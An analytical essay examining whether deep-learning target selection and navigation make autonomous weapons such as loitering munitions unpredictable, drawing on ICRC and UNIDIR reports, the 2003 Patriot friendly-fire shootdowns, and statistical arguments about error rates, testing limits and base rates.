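# Does Deep Learning Make Autonomous Weapons Unpredictable? Target Selection and Navigation

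## Autonomous weapons, their two functions, and deep learning

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to apply force to it, by firing at it or by flying into it and exploding. This definition is close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The weapon strikes when sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, a radar signal) match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will strike, but not which one, and not exactly when or where. States have long disagreed about how to define these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in Geneva that drafts possible rules on them.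 *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), from the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts this disagreement.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and many autonomous weapons contain none. A landmine qualifies because, once someone has laid it, any weight above a set limit sets it off. So does the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that protects warships from incoming missiles. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the gun's control program engages an object on the radar only if it is coming closer, its predicted path ends at the ship, and its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust both limits by hand. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented the first automatic air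 defence system during the Second World War, and Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with such systems.

Unlike those weapons, which wait for a target to approach, a loitering munition searches for one. It is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that hovers over an area until its sensors detect a target, then crashes into it. The best-known early model, the Israeli Harpy, homes in on enemy radars. Many writers call it an autonomous weapon, but *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that nobody outside the militaries concerned seems to know whether it has ever flown in its autonomous mode. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a count of 49 existing systems that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, and says such weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software.

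Deep learning is new to autonomous weapons, and there is little public evidence about its use in them. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources and found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The reference for the Kargu-2 came from the manufacturer's advertising. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes the Lancet as widely deployed in Ukraine and "reportedly" equipped with AI-based targeting. This evidence is too limited to settle how predictable these weapons are, which is one reason to start from how they work in principle.

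### One mission, two functions

Suppose a commander wants to use a loitering munition to destroy the missile launchers of an enemy air-defence battery that moves every few hours. She draws a box on the map, ten kilometres by ten, sets a limit of forty minutes, picks "launcher" as the target category and activates the weapon, after which no person does anything further.

Two of the weapon's functions matter here. The first, the navigate function, determines where the weapon goes. It steers the aircraft from the launch point to the box, guides it through a search pattern inside the box and turns it back at the edges. It works as intended if the weapon stays within its designated area.

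The select function determines which object the weapon engages. While the aircraft circles, its sensors pick up a barn, a tractor, a parked lorry and perhaps a launcher. For each object, the select function outputs either "engage" or "pass over". It works as intended if the weapon engages only intended military targets. ("Selects" is shorthand for the output of a program. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to describing machines as deciding or choosing, and the mission can be described without those terms.) Once the output for an object is "engage", the navigate function steers the weapon into it. If forty minutes pass without a match, the weapon lands or destroys itself, depending on the design.

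So the mission can go wrong in two basic ways. The weapon may strike the lorry, which is a false engagement because the lorry is not an intended military target. Or it may leave the box, which makes a false engagement more likely because the select function then encounters objects that it may never have been tested on and that the commander never considered.

Under the ICRC definition, autonomy in navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous, so a drone that flies itself to a place where a person then picks the target does not qualify. Navigation is not required either, since a mine does not navigate and still qualifies.

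It is not, because the same position paper requires the commander to judge beforehand whether every strike that might occur would be lawful, "throughout the entire area and during the whole period" of operation. She has to consider them all because she cannot know which strike will occur. Her judgement is reliable only if the weapon stays inside the area she assessed. If it strays two kilometres past each side of a ten-kilometre box, the ground it can reach grows from 100 square kilometres to 196, and she has assessed only about half of it. The other half may contain a village. The ICRC's 2019 study recommends limits on area and time to make a weapon's consequences more predictable, but a limit on area does that only when the weapon keeps to it.

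### What a deep network is

Either function can run on hand-written rules, a deep network, or a mixture of the two. A deep network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers used in that arithmetic are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. For example, a deep network might be trained to recognise launchers in images.

The designers start by collecting perhaps a hundred thousand pictures, each labeled as showing a launcher or not. The network takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, typically sets any negative total to zero, and passes the totals on. The next layer does the same with what it receives. The final layer turns the last totals into a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means "launcher". A network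 can have millions of weights, and they start out random, so at first the scores don't indicate whether a picture shows a launcher.

During training, the computer runs a picture through the network, compares the score with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the score closer to the label. For example, a unit in the network might have two inputs, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights 0.5 and −1.0. Its total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.10. If a higher total would bring the score closer to the label, one training step might move the weights to 0.58 and −0.97. The first weight shifts more because its input is larger. The same inputs now give about 0.17. After many passes through all the pictures, the scores agree with most of the labels.

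When training ends, the designers freeze the network's weights, which means the weights no longer change. The same input then always gives the same output, at least on the same hardware and software. When the weapon's camera captures a scene that was not in the training pictures, the network applies the same fixed arithmetic and produces a score, such as 0.93. If the score is above a threshold set by the designers, the weapon engages.

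A frozen network stops learning before anyone loads it into the weapon. This is easy to overlook because common definitions of machine learning emphasize adaptation. Bode and Watts, for example, quote a definition that describes machines "capable of adapting to their environment", which suggests a weapon that changes as it flies. Engineers could also build weapons that keep learning in the field, but those raise separate concerns.

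The Phalanx, by contrast, follows a rule that uses only a handful of quantities. Anyone who reads the rule can tell whether the gun will engage a given approaching object, and if the crew raises the minimum speed, they know which objects it will no longer engage. A network's weights cannot be read this way. The designers chose the examples and the training procedure, but training produced the criterion that separates launchers from lorries, and that criterion is spread over millions of numbers, none of which stands for "launcher" on its own. Testing cannot fully make up for this, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Even for a small grey image of 200 by 200 dots, with 256 shades for each dot, the number of possible images has more than 96,000 digits.

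*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes this as a contrast between deep networks, which often behave as "black boxes", and "deterministic software". The worry is reasonable, but the label is a poor fit because a network with frozen weights is also deterministic software. The network differs from the Phalanx rule in that a person cannot work out its output by reading it and has to run it. This difference is also one of degree. The ICRC observes that complexity makes rule-based software less predictable too, and the automatic target recognition that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, a technology that dates from the 1970s, got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental when they wrote.

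### Three kinds of predictability, and reliability

People who argue about whether a weapon is predictable often mean different things by "predictable". The terms that distinguish these meanings come from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR.

*Technical predictability* is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing. If the select function recognised 95 of 100 launchers in trials and recognises about 95 of 100 in war, it is technically predictable, even though it misses about five.

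*Operational predictability* is how well a user can foresee what the system will do in a given place and time. A commander wants to know this for a specific operation, and she cannot learn it from a success rate over a hundred trials. According to Bode and Watts, who draw on Holland Michel, operational predictability depends on how complex the task and surroundings are, how many systems interact, and how well the operator understands the system.

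*Predictability of outcomes* is how well a user can foresee the effects of using the system, including harm to civilians. The weapon may strike a launcher exactly as the commander expected, but the explosion may also kill a family sheltering behind a nearby wall.

Even without a neural network, a weapon can work predictably and still have unpredictable outcomes. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which can be reliably set off by anything above a certain weight, although whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. An anti-radar loitering munition has the same problem to a lesser degree. It may attack only one type of radar signal, but its user still does not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. The ICRC uses predictability in a "narrow" sense to mean knowing the process by which a system works, and in a "broad" sense to mean knowing the result.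 The narrow sense differs slightly from technical predictability, because a frozen network could perform in the field just as it did in testing while its users had very little idea how it arrived at its scores.

Predictability is different from reliability, which measures how often a system fails. A mine that always detonates under the right weight is highly reliable, but it can still kill a farmer. A weapon can also fail predictably. An object that approaches a warship below the Phalanx's lower speed limit will get through every time, and a crew that knows this can watch for slow objects by other means.

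An example with invented figures shows why the distinction between reliability and predictability matters to a commander. Weapon A makes a false engagement in 5 of every 100 missions, always in fog. Weapon B makes one in only 1 of every 100, but no one can find a pattern. B is more reliable, but a commander can avoid A's known errors by not using it in fog and has no similar way to avoid B's. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, add that a system's correct results can be unpredictable as well as its incorrect ones. A weapon can therefore surprise its user even when it finds the right target, if it does so by a route nobody expected.

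Predictability also comes in degrees, and it describes a weapon in a particular setting more than the weapon alone. Spazian and colleagues say that it is neither static nor universally measurable. The same loitering munition might be predictable enough over open sea but not over a town. Oddly, in the same passage they also describe autonomous weapons as "inherently unpredictable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictability varies with the surroundings and the user.

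### "Necessarily"

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* warns that an opaque object-identification program in an autonomous weapon could lead to mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen. That much is hard to deny. A stronger claim is that any weapon relying on deep learning to select targets or navigate must be unpredictable, whatever its design and wherever it is used. The 2019 ICRC study comes close to this claim by calling the functioning of deep networks "neither predictable nor explainable", without qualification. The ICRC also wants a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons. If the stronger claim is true, that treaty would rule out every autonomous weapon that uses a deep network for either function. Otherwise, someone has to examine each design and each use.

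The claim that deep learning *necessarily* makes an autonomous weapon unpredictable is hard to establish. Even a long list of networks that failed in surprising ways would not prove it, since the next design might do better. The claim is easier to refute, because it takes only one weapon with a frozen network that is predictable enough in one stated setting. A fair test must also compare the weapon with a rule-based one doing the same job in the same place. If the user could predict the rule-based weapon no better, the unpredictability comes from the job or the place. Even if the claim is false in this strict form, most of the weapons that armies actually build with deep learning could still be too unpredictable to use.

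## The argument that deep learning must be unpredictable

People who believe that deep learning makes a weapon unpredictable, whatever its design, mostly rely on one argument. It starts from the fact that a trained network is opaque:

1. The designers of a deep network did not write the rules it follows.
2. Nobody can read those rules in the finished weights.
3. What nobody can read, nobody can predict.
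4. So nobody can predict what a weapon will do if a deep network selects its targets or steers it.

Few writers set out all four steps, but many assert some of them strongly. The ICRC's 2019 study concludes that machine-learned programs have "much more unpredictable" outputs than programs whose developers specify how they work, because neither developer nor user knows what the program has learned. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, reports in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that some people call learning weapons "unpredictable by design" because the weapons in effect write their own rules. Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017), a study for the American research organisation CNA, calls AI "fundamentally unpredictable". Colijn and Podar's *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that testing cannot make up for opacity,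 because people cannot measure or control what they do not understand.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The designers of a trained network set much of it by hand, including the threshold and the list of possible outputs, although nobody wrote the criterion by which it separates launchers from lorries. However training goes, the loitering munition's select function can output only "engage" or "pass over", and the ICRC's study observes that the options open to a system constrain what it finally does. Whether a person wrote the criterion also matters less to the user than it may seem. The commander did not write the Phalanx's rules either, and she relies on somebody having found out what the gun does.

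The phrase "unpredictable by design" also blurs two points in time. Before training, nobody knows what a network will learn. The ICRC gives the example of a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Nobody had foreseen this, but the developers saw it happen in a simulation, and from then on they knew. Once the weights are frozen, the designers can study what training produced for as long as they like before any army buys it. (Defina, like Colijn and Podar, also worries about weapons that go on learning after activation. This answer does not cover them.)

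The ICRC compares training by trial and error to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. We can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which route it will take. An unpredictable route is a bigger problem for the navigate function than for the select function. If the select function reliably outputs "engage" for launchers and for nothing else, the commander does not need to know the arithmetic in between. But she does need to know the route the weapon will navigate, because a weapon that reaches the launcher by way of a village outside the box has failed.

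### Rules that nobody can read

Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two ways a system can be opaque. It is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the skill or time, or if it has too many parts to go through. It is opaque in principle if no human could understand it. They think virtually every system trained on large amounts of data is opaque in both ways. Engineers may also retrain a system within weeks or months, so a full review of one version would come out after the next had replaced it.

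The claim that deep networks are opaque in principle may be too strong. Anyone with access to a frozen network can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication. They can't yet say in words what the numbers jointly represent, though researchers might one day be able to explain this partly. But an army that has to decide this year whether to field a weapon can't wait for that research, so opacity in practice is enough to make the premise true for its purposes.

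### Does prediction require reading?

The argument therefore depends on the assumption that if nobody can read a system, nobody can predict it. Holland Michel asks that military AI do what people expect, and do so for reasons they can understand. If these are separate demands, a system could meet one and fail the other.

A system's rules can be easy to read while its behavior is hard to predict, and the reverse is also possible. For example, take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, from 28 it takes 18, and from 27 it takes 111, and the obvious way to find this out is to carry out the steps. Larger programs can also surprise people, whether or not they use deep learning. Ilachinski bases his case for unpredictability partly on AlphaGo, the deep-learning program that beat the Go champion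 Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game so stunned Lee that he left the room for fifteen minutes. But Ilachinski also recounts how a pawn sacrifice by IBM's Deep Blue stunned the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1996 game, and experts had crafted Deep Blue's method of scoring positions by hand.

A system can be hard to interpret and still fairly easy to predict. A network with frozen weights is a fixed function. Testers can copy it exactly, which they can't do with a soldier, and the copy will give the same answer every time they run it on the same picture.

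This reply is only partly successful, because the commander does not have the images the system will later process. Taddeo and colleagues define the "predictability problem" by how well anyone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" For them, it does not matter that an outcome follows logically from the system's workings if nobody could foresee it at deployment. They are right, because the commander needs to know in advance what the system will do, and a fixed function guarantees only that the same input will produce the same output.

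Testers can estimate how often the network will be wrong by measuring its errors on a sample. Suppose they show it 1,000 objects that are not launchers, drawn from the sort of place where the weapon will operate, and it outputs "engage" for 10 of them. The commander can then expect about one wrong output per hundred such objects, without anyone examining the network's weights, though she will not know which objects it will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduces a research field of that name with a similar aim, which is to anticipate indicators such as performance and safety rather than every output.

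Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, but they could predict its effects fairly well because so many patients had taken it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, similarly notes that soldiers trust their comrades and military dogs without being able to see into their minds. Wood argues that if an opaque military system worked as intended in every one of a great many test conditions, its users would have good grounds to call it capable and reliable.

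Wood's argument is about trust, however, and people can trust what they cannot predict. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners, who trust their animals, are not always the best at predicting them, and also writes that black-box systems tend to bring "a degree of necessary unpredictability". The comparison with soldiers has another weakness. Besides knowing a soldier's record, a commander can guess what will confuse a sentry at three in the morning because she could make the same mistakes herself. According to the ICRC, image-recognition networks make mistakes that no human would make, so her own experience is a poor guide to them and she may have only the network's record to go on.

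### Where a measured frequency holds

The record is a good guide only while conditions stay similar. Most adults tolerate the antibiotic chloramphenicol, for example, but in the 1950s it killed newborn babies, whose livers could not yet break it down. Doctors could not have predicted these deaths from the frequencies they had observed in adults, even though those frequencies were accurate.

The same thing can happen with a select function. Suppose that of the 1,000 objects in a test, 900 stood in open desert and 100 on farmland, and that the network wrongly output "engage" for one of the desert objects and five of the farmland ones. Its overall error rate is 0.6 per cent, but a commander who sends the weapon over farmland should expect 5 per cent, more than eight times as much. She can use the farmland figure only if the testers recorded the terrain. Otherwise she will rely on the overall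 figure and expect too few errors, even though the network performs exactly as it did in the test.

Conditions also change during a war. Colijn and Podar point out that armies may change their uniforms, and that the surroundings look less like the training data the longer the fighting lasts. In 2025 UNIDIR likewise traced unpredictable outcomes of military AI to the quality, availability and biases of data. These problems would arise even if people could understand how the network works.

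The best version of the opacity argument is that people can forecast the behaviour of a system they don't understand, but will find it hard to tell where the forecast stops holding. Once doctors understood why chloramphenicol had killed the babies, they could work out which other patients were at risk, starting with those whose livers worked badly. Nobody starts with that kind of knowledge about a deep network, so it is hard to know which differences between situations matter. Terrain might matter, or the angle of the sun, or a colour of paint that happened to be common in the training pictures. Wood and Rebera observe that users may be unable to restrict a weapon's deployment to avoid its mistakes, because they may not know which mistakes are possible.

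### What explanations add

If nobody knows which conditions affect a network's output, it would help to find out what the network responds to. Engineers have developed methods for this, called explainable AI. In one common method, they cover a small part of a picture with a grey patch, run the network again, and measure how far the score falls. Repeating this over the whole picture produces a map of the parts that influenced the score most.

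Suppose a picture of a launcher in the desert scores 0.93. With the launch tubes covered it still scores 0.90, but with the tyre tracks covered it drops to 0.30. These scores suggest something an error rate would not reveal: the network may output "engage" for a lorry that leaves similar tracks, and it may miss a launcher parked on tarmac. The testers can check both guesses, retrain the network, or tell the commander where not to use it. An explanation used this way helps testers decide what to test next. Wood accepts that a growing body of research, some of it from 2025, shows how such methods could reduce some of the risks of opaque systems.

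An explanation can also mislead. Many methods approximate a complicated network with a simpler model, which cannot match the network everywhere, or people would use the simpler model instead. Wood, citing earlier work by Cynthia Rudin and others, notes that models with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models without them. Maps like the one above also show only which part of an image the network relied on, not what it classified that part as. If a network misclassifies a lorry as a launcher, the map may still highlight the lorry precisely, and a reviewer who sees that the network "looked at the vehicle" could easily approve the wrong output.

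Wood adds that a wrong explanation may damage trust more than having none, because users of a system that offers no explanations at least know they must judge for themselves. Experiments with operators could test this claim about how users would react. A plausible explanation may also persuade people to rely on an output they should have questioned, and in a weapon this opposite danger seems at least as serious.

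An autonomous weapon also has nobody to read the explanation when it would matter most, just before a strike. A doctor can look at the map before acting on a diagnosis, but a commander does nothing further after activating the weapon. Explanations can therefore help only before the mission, in testing, or afterwards, when investigators want to know why the weapon struck a lorry.

### A weapon whose rules people could read

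The American Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system in service since the early 1980s, offers a test of how much readable rules would help. In 2003 its software classified the objects on its radar by criteria that people had programmed. Human crews operated it, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon in the cases that follow, but its software did much of what a select function does.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which friendly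 aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado's flight profile had met the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The board listed seven other contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of electronic challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited,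 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's identification equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US officials said the equipment's failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft.

A week and a half later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, among others, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

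The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, assessed the Patriot system as a whole. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged its missile defence a substantial success. But its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense. In Iraq, the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, and with about 60 Patriot units watching, there were possibly millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million each time, two million opportunities would produce two such mistakes on average, with only about a one-in-seven chance of none. The board recommended giving operators more control.

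Patriot's rate of friendly fire is much higher when measured per engagement than per flight. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent of the times they fired.

Hawley also reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. In theory, anyone with the criteria and the approach procedure for the Tornado's base could have worked out that a descending aircraft might match the criteria. As far as the inquiries show, nobody did so in time, so Patriot's users were taken by surprise even though its rules were readable. The tests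 did reveal the weakness, although the army failed to act on it. Such tests do not require anyone to read the rules, so they work equally well for an opaque network.

Readable rules did help afterwards, because the British board could say what was wrong with the criteria and recommend what they should have been based on. If a deep network had classified the Tornado, investigators could have reproduced the error from the recorded radar data, but they would have found no rule to correct. They would have had to retrain and retest the network, and they could not have been sure that the new version had no new faults. Deep learning therefore makes errors harder to diagnose and fix, even where its behaviour is no harder to predict.

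### Triggered by the surroundings

The Patriot shootings fit a broader view, shared by the ICRC, that every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree because its surroundings trigger it. The ICRC also holds that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, which concerns how the system works.

If "unpredictable" means only that the surroundings determine what the weapon strikes, then landmines and the Phalanx are unpredictable too, which makes it harder to blame deep learning. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would then cover all of them, so a ban meant to cover only some has to refer to a degree of unpredictability. The ICRC allowed for degrees in 2019, when it doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". This implies that some uses might be acceptable, and the ICRC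 did not say that a weapon with a deep network could never be among them.

The opacity argument shows that nobody can confirm how a deep network will behave by inspecting it, and that whoever fields one has to rely on evidence from running it. But it does not show that the network's behaviour is unpredictable, because its premise that nobody can predict what they cannot read is false. The argument could instead use the weaker premise that nobody can tell well enough how far an opaque network's test results extend beyond the test conditions. Whether that is true depends on how sharply the errors of trained networks rise when conditions change, and on whether testers can find the limits before the weapon crosses them.

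## Selecting targets: how the decision is made and its errors measured

Nobody can confirm a network's behaviour by reading it, so the evidence has to come from counting its errors. Errors enter the select function at several points, some of which have nothing to do with deep learning. Some errors are much easier to forecast than others.

### From the sensor to "engage"

When the loitering munition flies over a parked lorry, haze, glare, darkness or distance may leave little of the lorry in the camera's picture. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) used infrared pictures of people that drones had taken from 60 to 130 metres up. The median person measured 12 pixels by 19, and the smallest about 4 by 12. Engineers can predict much of this loss of detail from optics, without knowing anything about the network. At twice the distance, the same lorry covers about a quarter as many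 pixels.

Next, in detection, the program draws a box around each part of the picture that may contain an object. It may draw a box around a rock or miss a launcher under a tree. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no score, so the weapon's own scores don't reveal the miss. Only testers who know what was on the ground can count misses. Older detectors also make errors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, describes a family of them designed to keep the rate of false alarms constant. They typically assume a certain pattern in the background, and false alarms rise where the ground does not fit it.

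The program then gives each box a score for every class on its list. In many current systems, one network does both steps in a single pass. Suppose the network's final totals for the lorry are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tractor". A common formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum. The scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. They always add up to 1, even if the box contains an ambulance and none of the classes fits it.

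Here the lorry has received a high launcher score. Tests can show how often lorries in general are scored this way, but the cause may lie outside the lorry. When Zhang and Su swapped the backgrounds in their pictures of people, the detector's confidence changed even though the people stayed the same.

Finally, the program compares the score with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a launcher score of 0.936 produces "engage". This step is a line of ordinary code, and anyone who has the score can predict its result with certainty.

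A weapon can label an object correctly and still attack the wrong target. For example, a launcher that the commander's own side captured yesterday still looks like a launcher. The legal scholar Joshua Hughes lists the inability to understand context as one of the inherent limits of deep learning in target recognition. The Phalanx has the same limit, since its rule uses only an object's path and speed. Designers cannot predict the number of these errors from tests on pictures, because it depends on how many captured launchers are in the search area, which the commander may know better than they do.

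### Where to set the threshold

Launchers tend to score higher than other objects, but the two ranges of scores overlap. A higher threshold therefore prevents some false engagements at the price of more missed targets, and a lower one does the opposite. Suppose testers show a network 1,000 launchers and 10,000 other objects and try four thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other objects wrongly flagged |
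|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.01% |

Every row has at least one of the two errors. Designers would need a better sensor or a better network to reduce one error without increasing the other. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same trade-off in systems that flag people as suspects, where stricter criteria sharply reduce false flags but increase the share of real targets missed.

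The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Near a village, a commander might accept missing half the launchers to reduce false alarms. The crew of a ship under missile attack might accept many false alarms, because a single miss could sink the ship. In both cases, a person chooses the threshold and can use the test results to predict how many objects it will let through, but not which ones. A Phalanx crew can adjust speed limits in a similar way, but can also predict which objects a new limit will let through.

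A test result therefore tells a commander little unless it was measured at the threshold her weapon will use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how Oksuz and others make this argument about detectors in general. The paper adds that engineers usually set thresholds on familiar data, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate once the weather changes.

### What a clean test record can promise

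Suppose the testers show the network 3,000 objects that are not launchers, and it flags none of them. The true rate of false flags may still be above zero, but the testers can put an upper limit on it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false flags is 1 − *p* in one trial and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* independent trials. Setting the second expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would produce no false flags.

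Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its arithmetic is the same for drugs, manufactured parts and deep networks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use in drug safety, where it sets an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw during the trials. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023) gives industry a formal method for samples in which inspectors find no defective items.

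The rule requires more trials as the limit gets lower. A limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 error-free trials, and one in a million takes three million. A single false flag among 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If the designers then retrain the network to fix this, the weights change, and strictly speaking the testers have to start counting again. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to establish statistical confidence in it. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but only trials that closely resemble real missions should count.

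The rule also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one reveals nothing about the result of the next, but frames from the same video are far from independent. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on US Army infrared recordings of vehicles driving in circles at ten miles an hour. At thirty frames a second, a vehicle moves about fifteen centimetres between frames. One test set held 2,880 frames of a single vehicle, but they came from only eight one-minute videos, which had also supplied training frames. If a network made no errors on such a set, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.1 per cent. Counting each video as one trial would raise that limit to about 31 per cent. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between the two, but the rule gives no way to calculate it.

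The trials must also contain the same mix of objects, terrain, weather and viewing angles as the mission. According to Colijn and Podar, developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a part for training and a part for testing. The test part is then representative of the collection, which may itself be a poor sample of the war. Testers must also calculate the limit separately for each setting. If only 150 of the 3,000 clean trials took place over farmland, the limit for farmland is 2 per cent, twenty times the overall figure.

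Public test sets for military vehicles are often much too small to establish limits of this kind. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) used about 50 pictures of each of 18 vehicle types, with about 30 per type for testing. If a system classified all 30 correctly, its error rate for that type could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

### Ten launchers among a thousand objects

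Even with an accurately measured error rate, a commander cannot know how many of the weapon's selections will be wrong, because that also depends on what is in the box. Suppose the box contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military, and the network runs at the 0.80 threshold. On average, it flags 95 per cent of the 10 military objects, or 9.5, and 1 per cent of the other 990, or 9.9. Of the 19.4 objects it flags, 51 per cent are not military.

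Yet almost 99 per cent of the network's outputs in this example are correct. Non-military objects are so numerous that the small share the network wrongly flags outnumbers the real targets it flags. A loitering munition that met the objects in random order and crashed into the first one it flagged would be slightly more likely to hit a wrong target than a right one.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Write π for the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), *s* for the share of targets that the network flags, and *q* for the share of other objects that it flags. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* gives the chance that a flagged object is a real target as:

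*s*π / (*s*π + *q*(1 − π))

With π = 0.01, *s* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.01, this comes to 49 per cent. For nine in ten selections in the same box to be right, the network must wrongly flag no more than about 0.11 per cent of the other objects. To show that with the rule of three, the testers would need about 2,800 trials without a false flag. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) makes a similar calculation for programs that look for damaged buildings in photographs. If 5 per cent of buildings have damage and a program finds all of it, the program must wrongly flag fewer than 0.58 per cent of the undamaged ones for nine in ten of its alarms to be right.

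Now suppose the commander sends a weapon with the same error rates to a stretch of open sea containing 10 warships and 10 other vessels. It flags 9.5 warships and 0.1 other vessels on average, so about 1 per cent of its selections are wrong instead of 51, even though the network is the same. If the area contained no civilian objects, the weapon could not select one, however high its error rate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, gives undersea warfare as an example of a setting without civilians.

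The sea example assumes that the network errs no more often with fishing boats than with tractors, which would have to be tested. Some seas are also crowded. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested a program that matches vessels between pairs of satellite images, a different task from recognising warships. With 5 to 30 vessels, as off Long Beach in California, its matches could all be correct. It did worse in busy anchorages, where similar ships lay close together.

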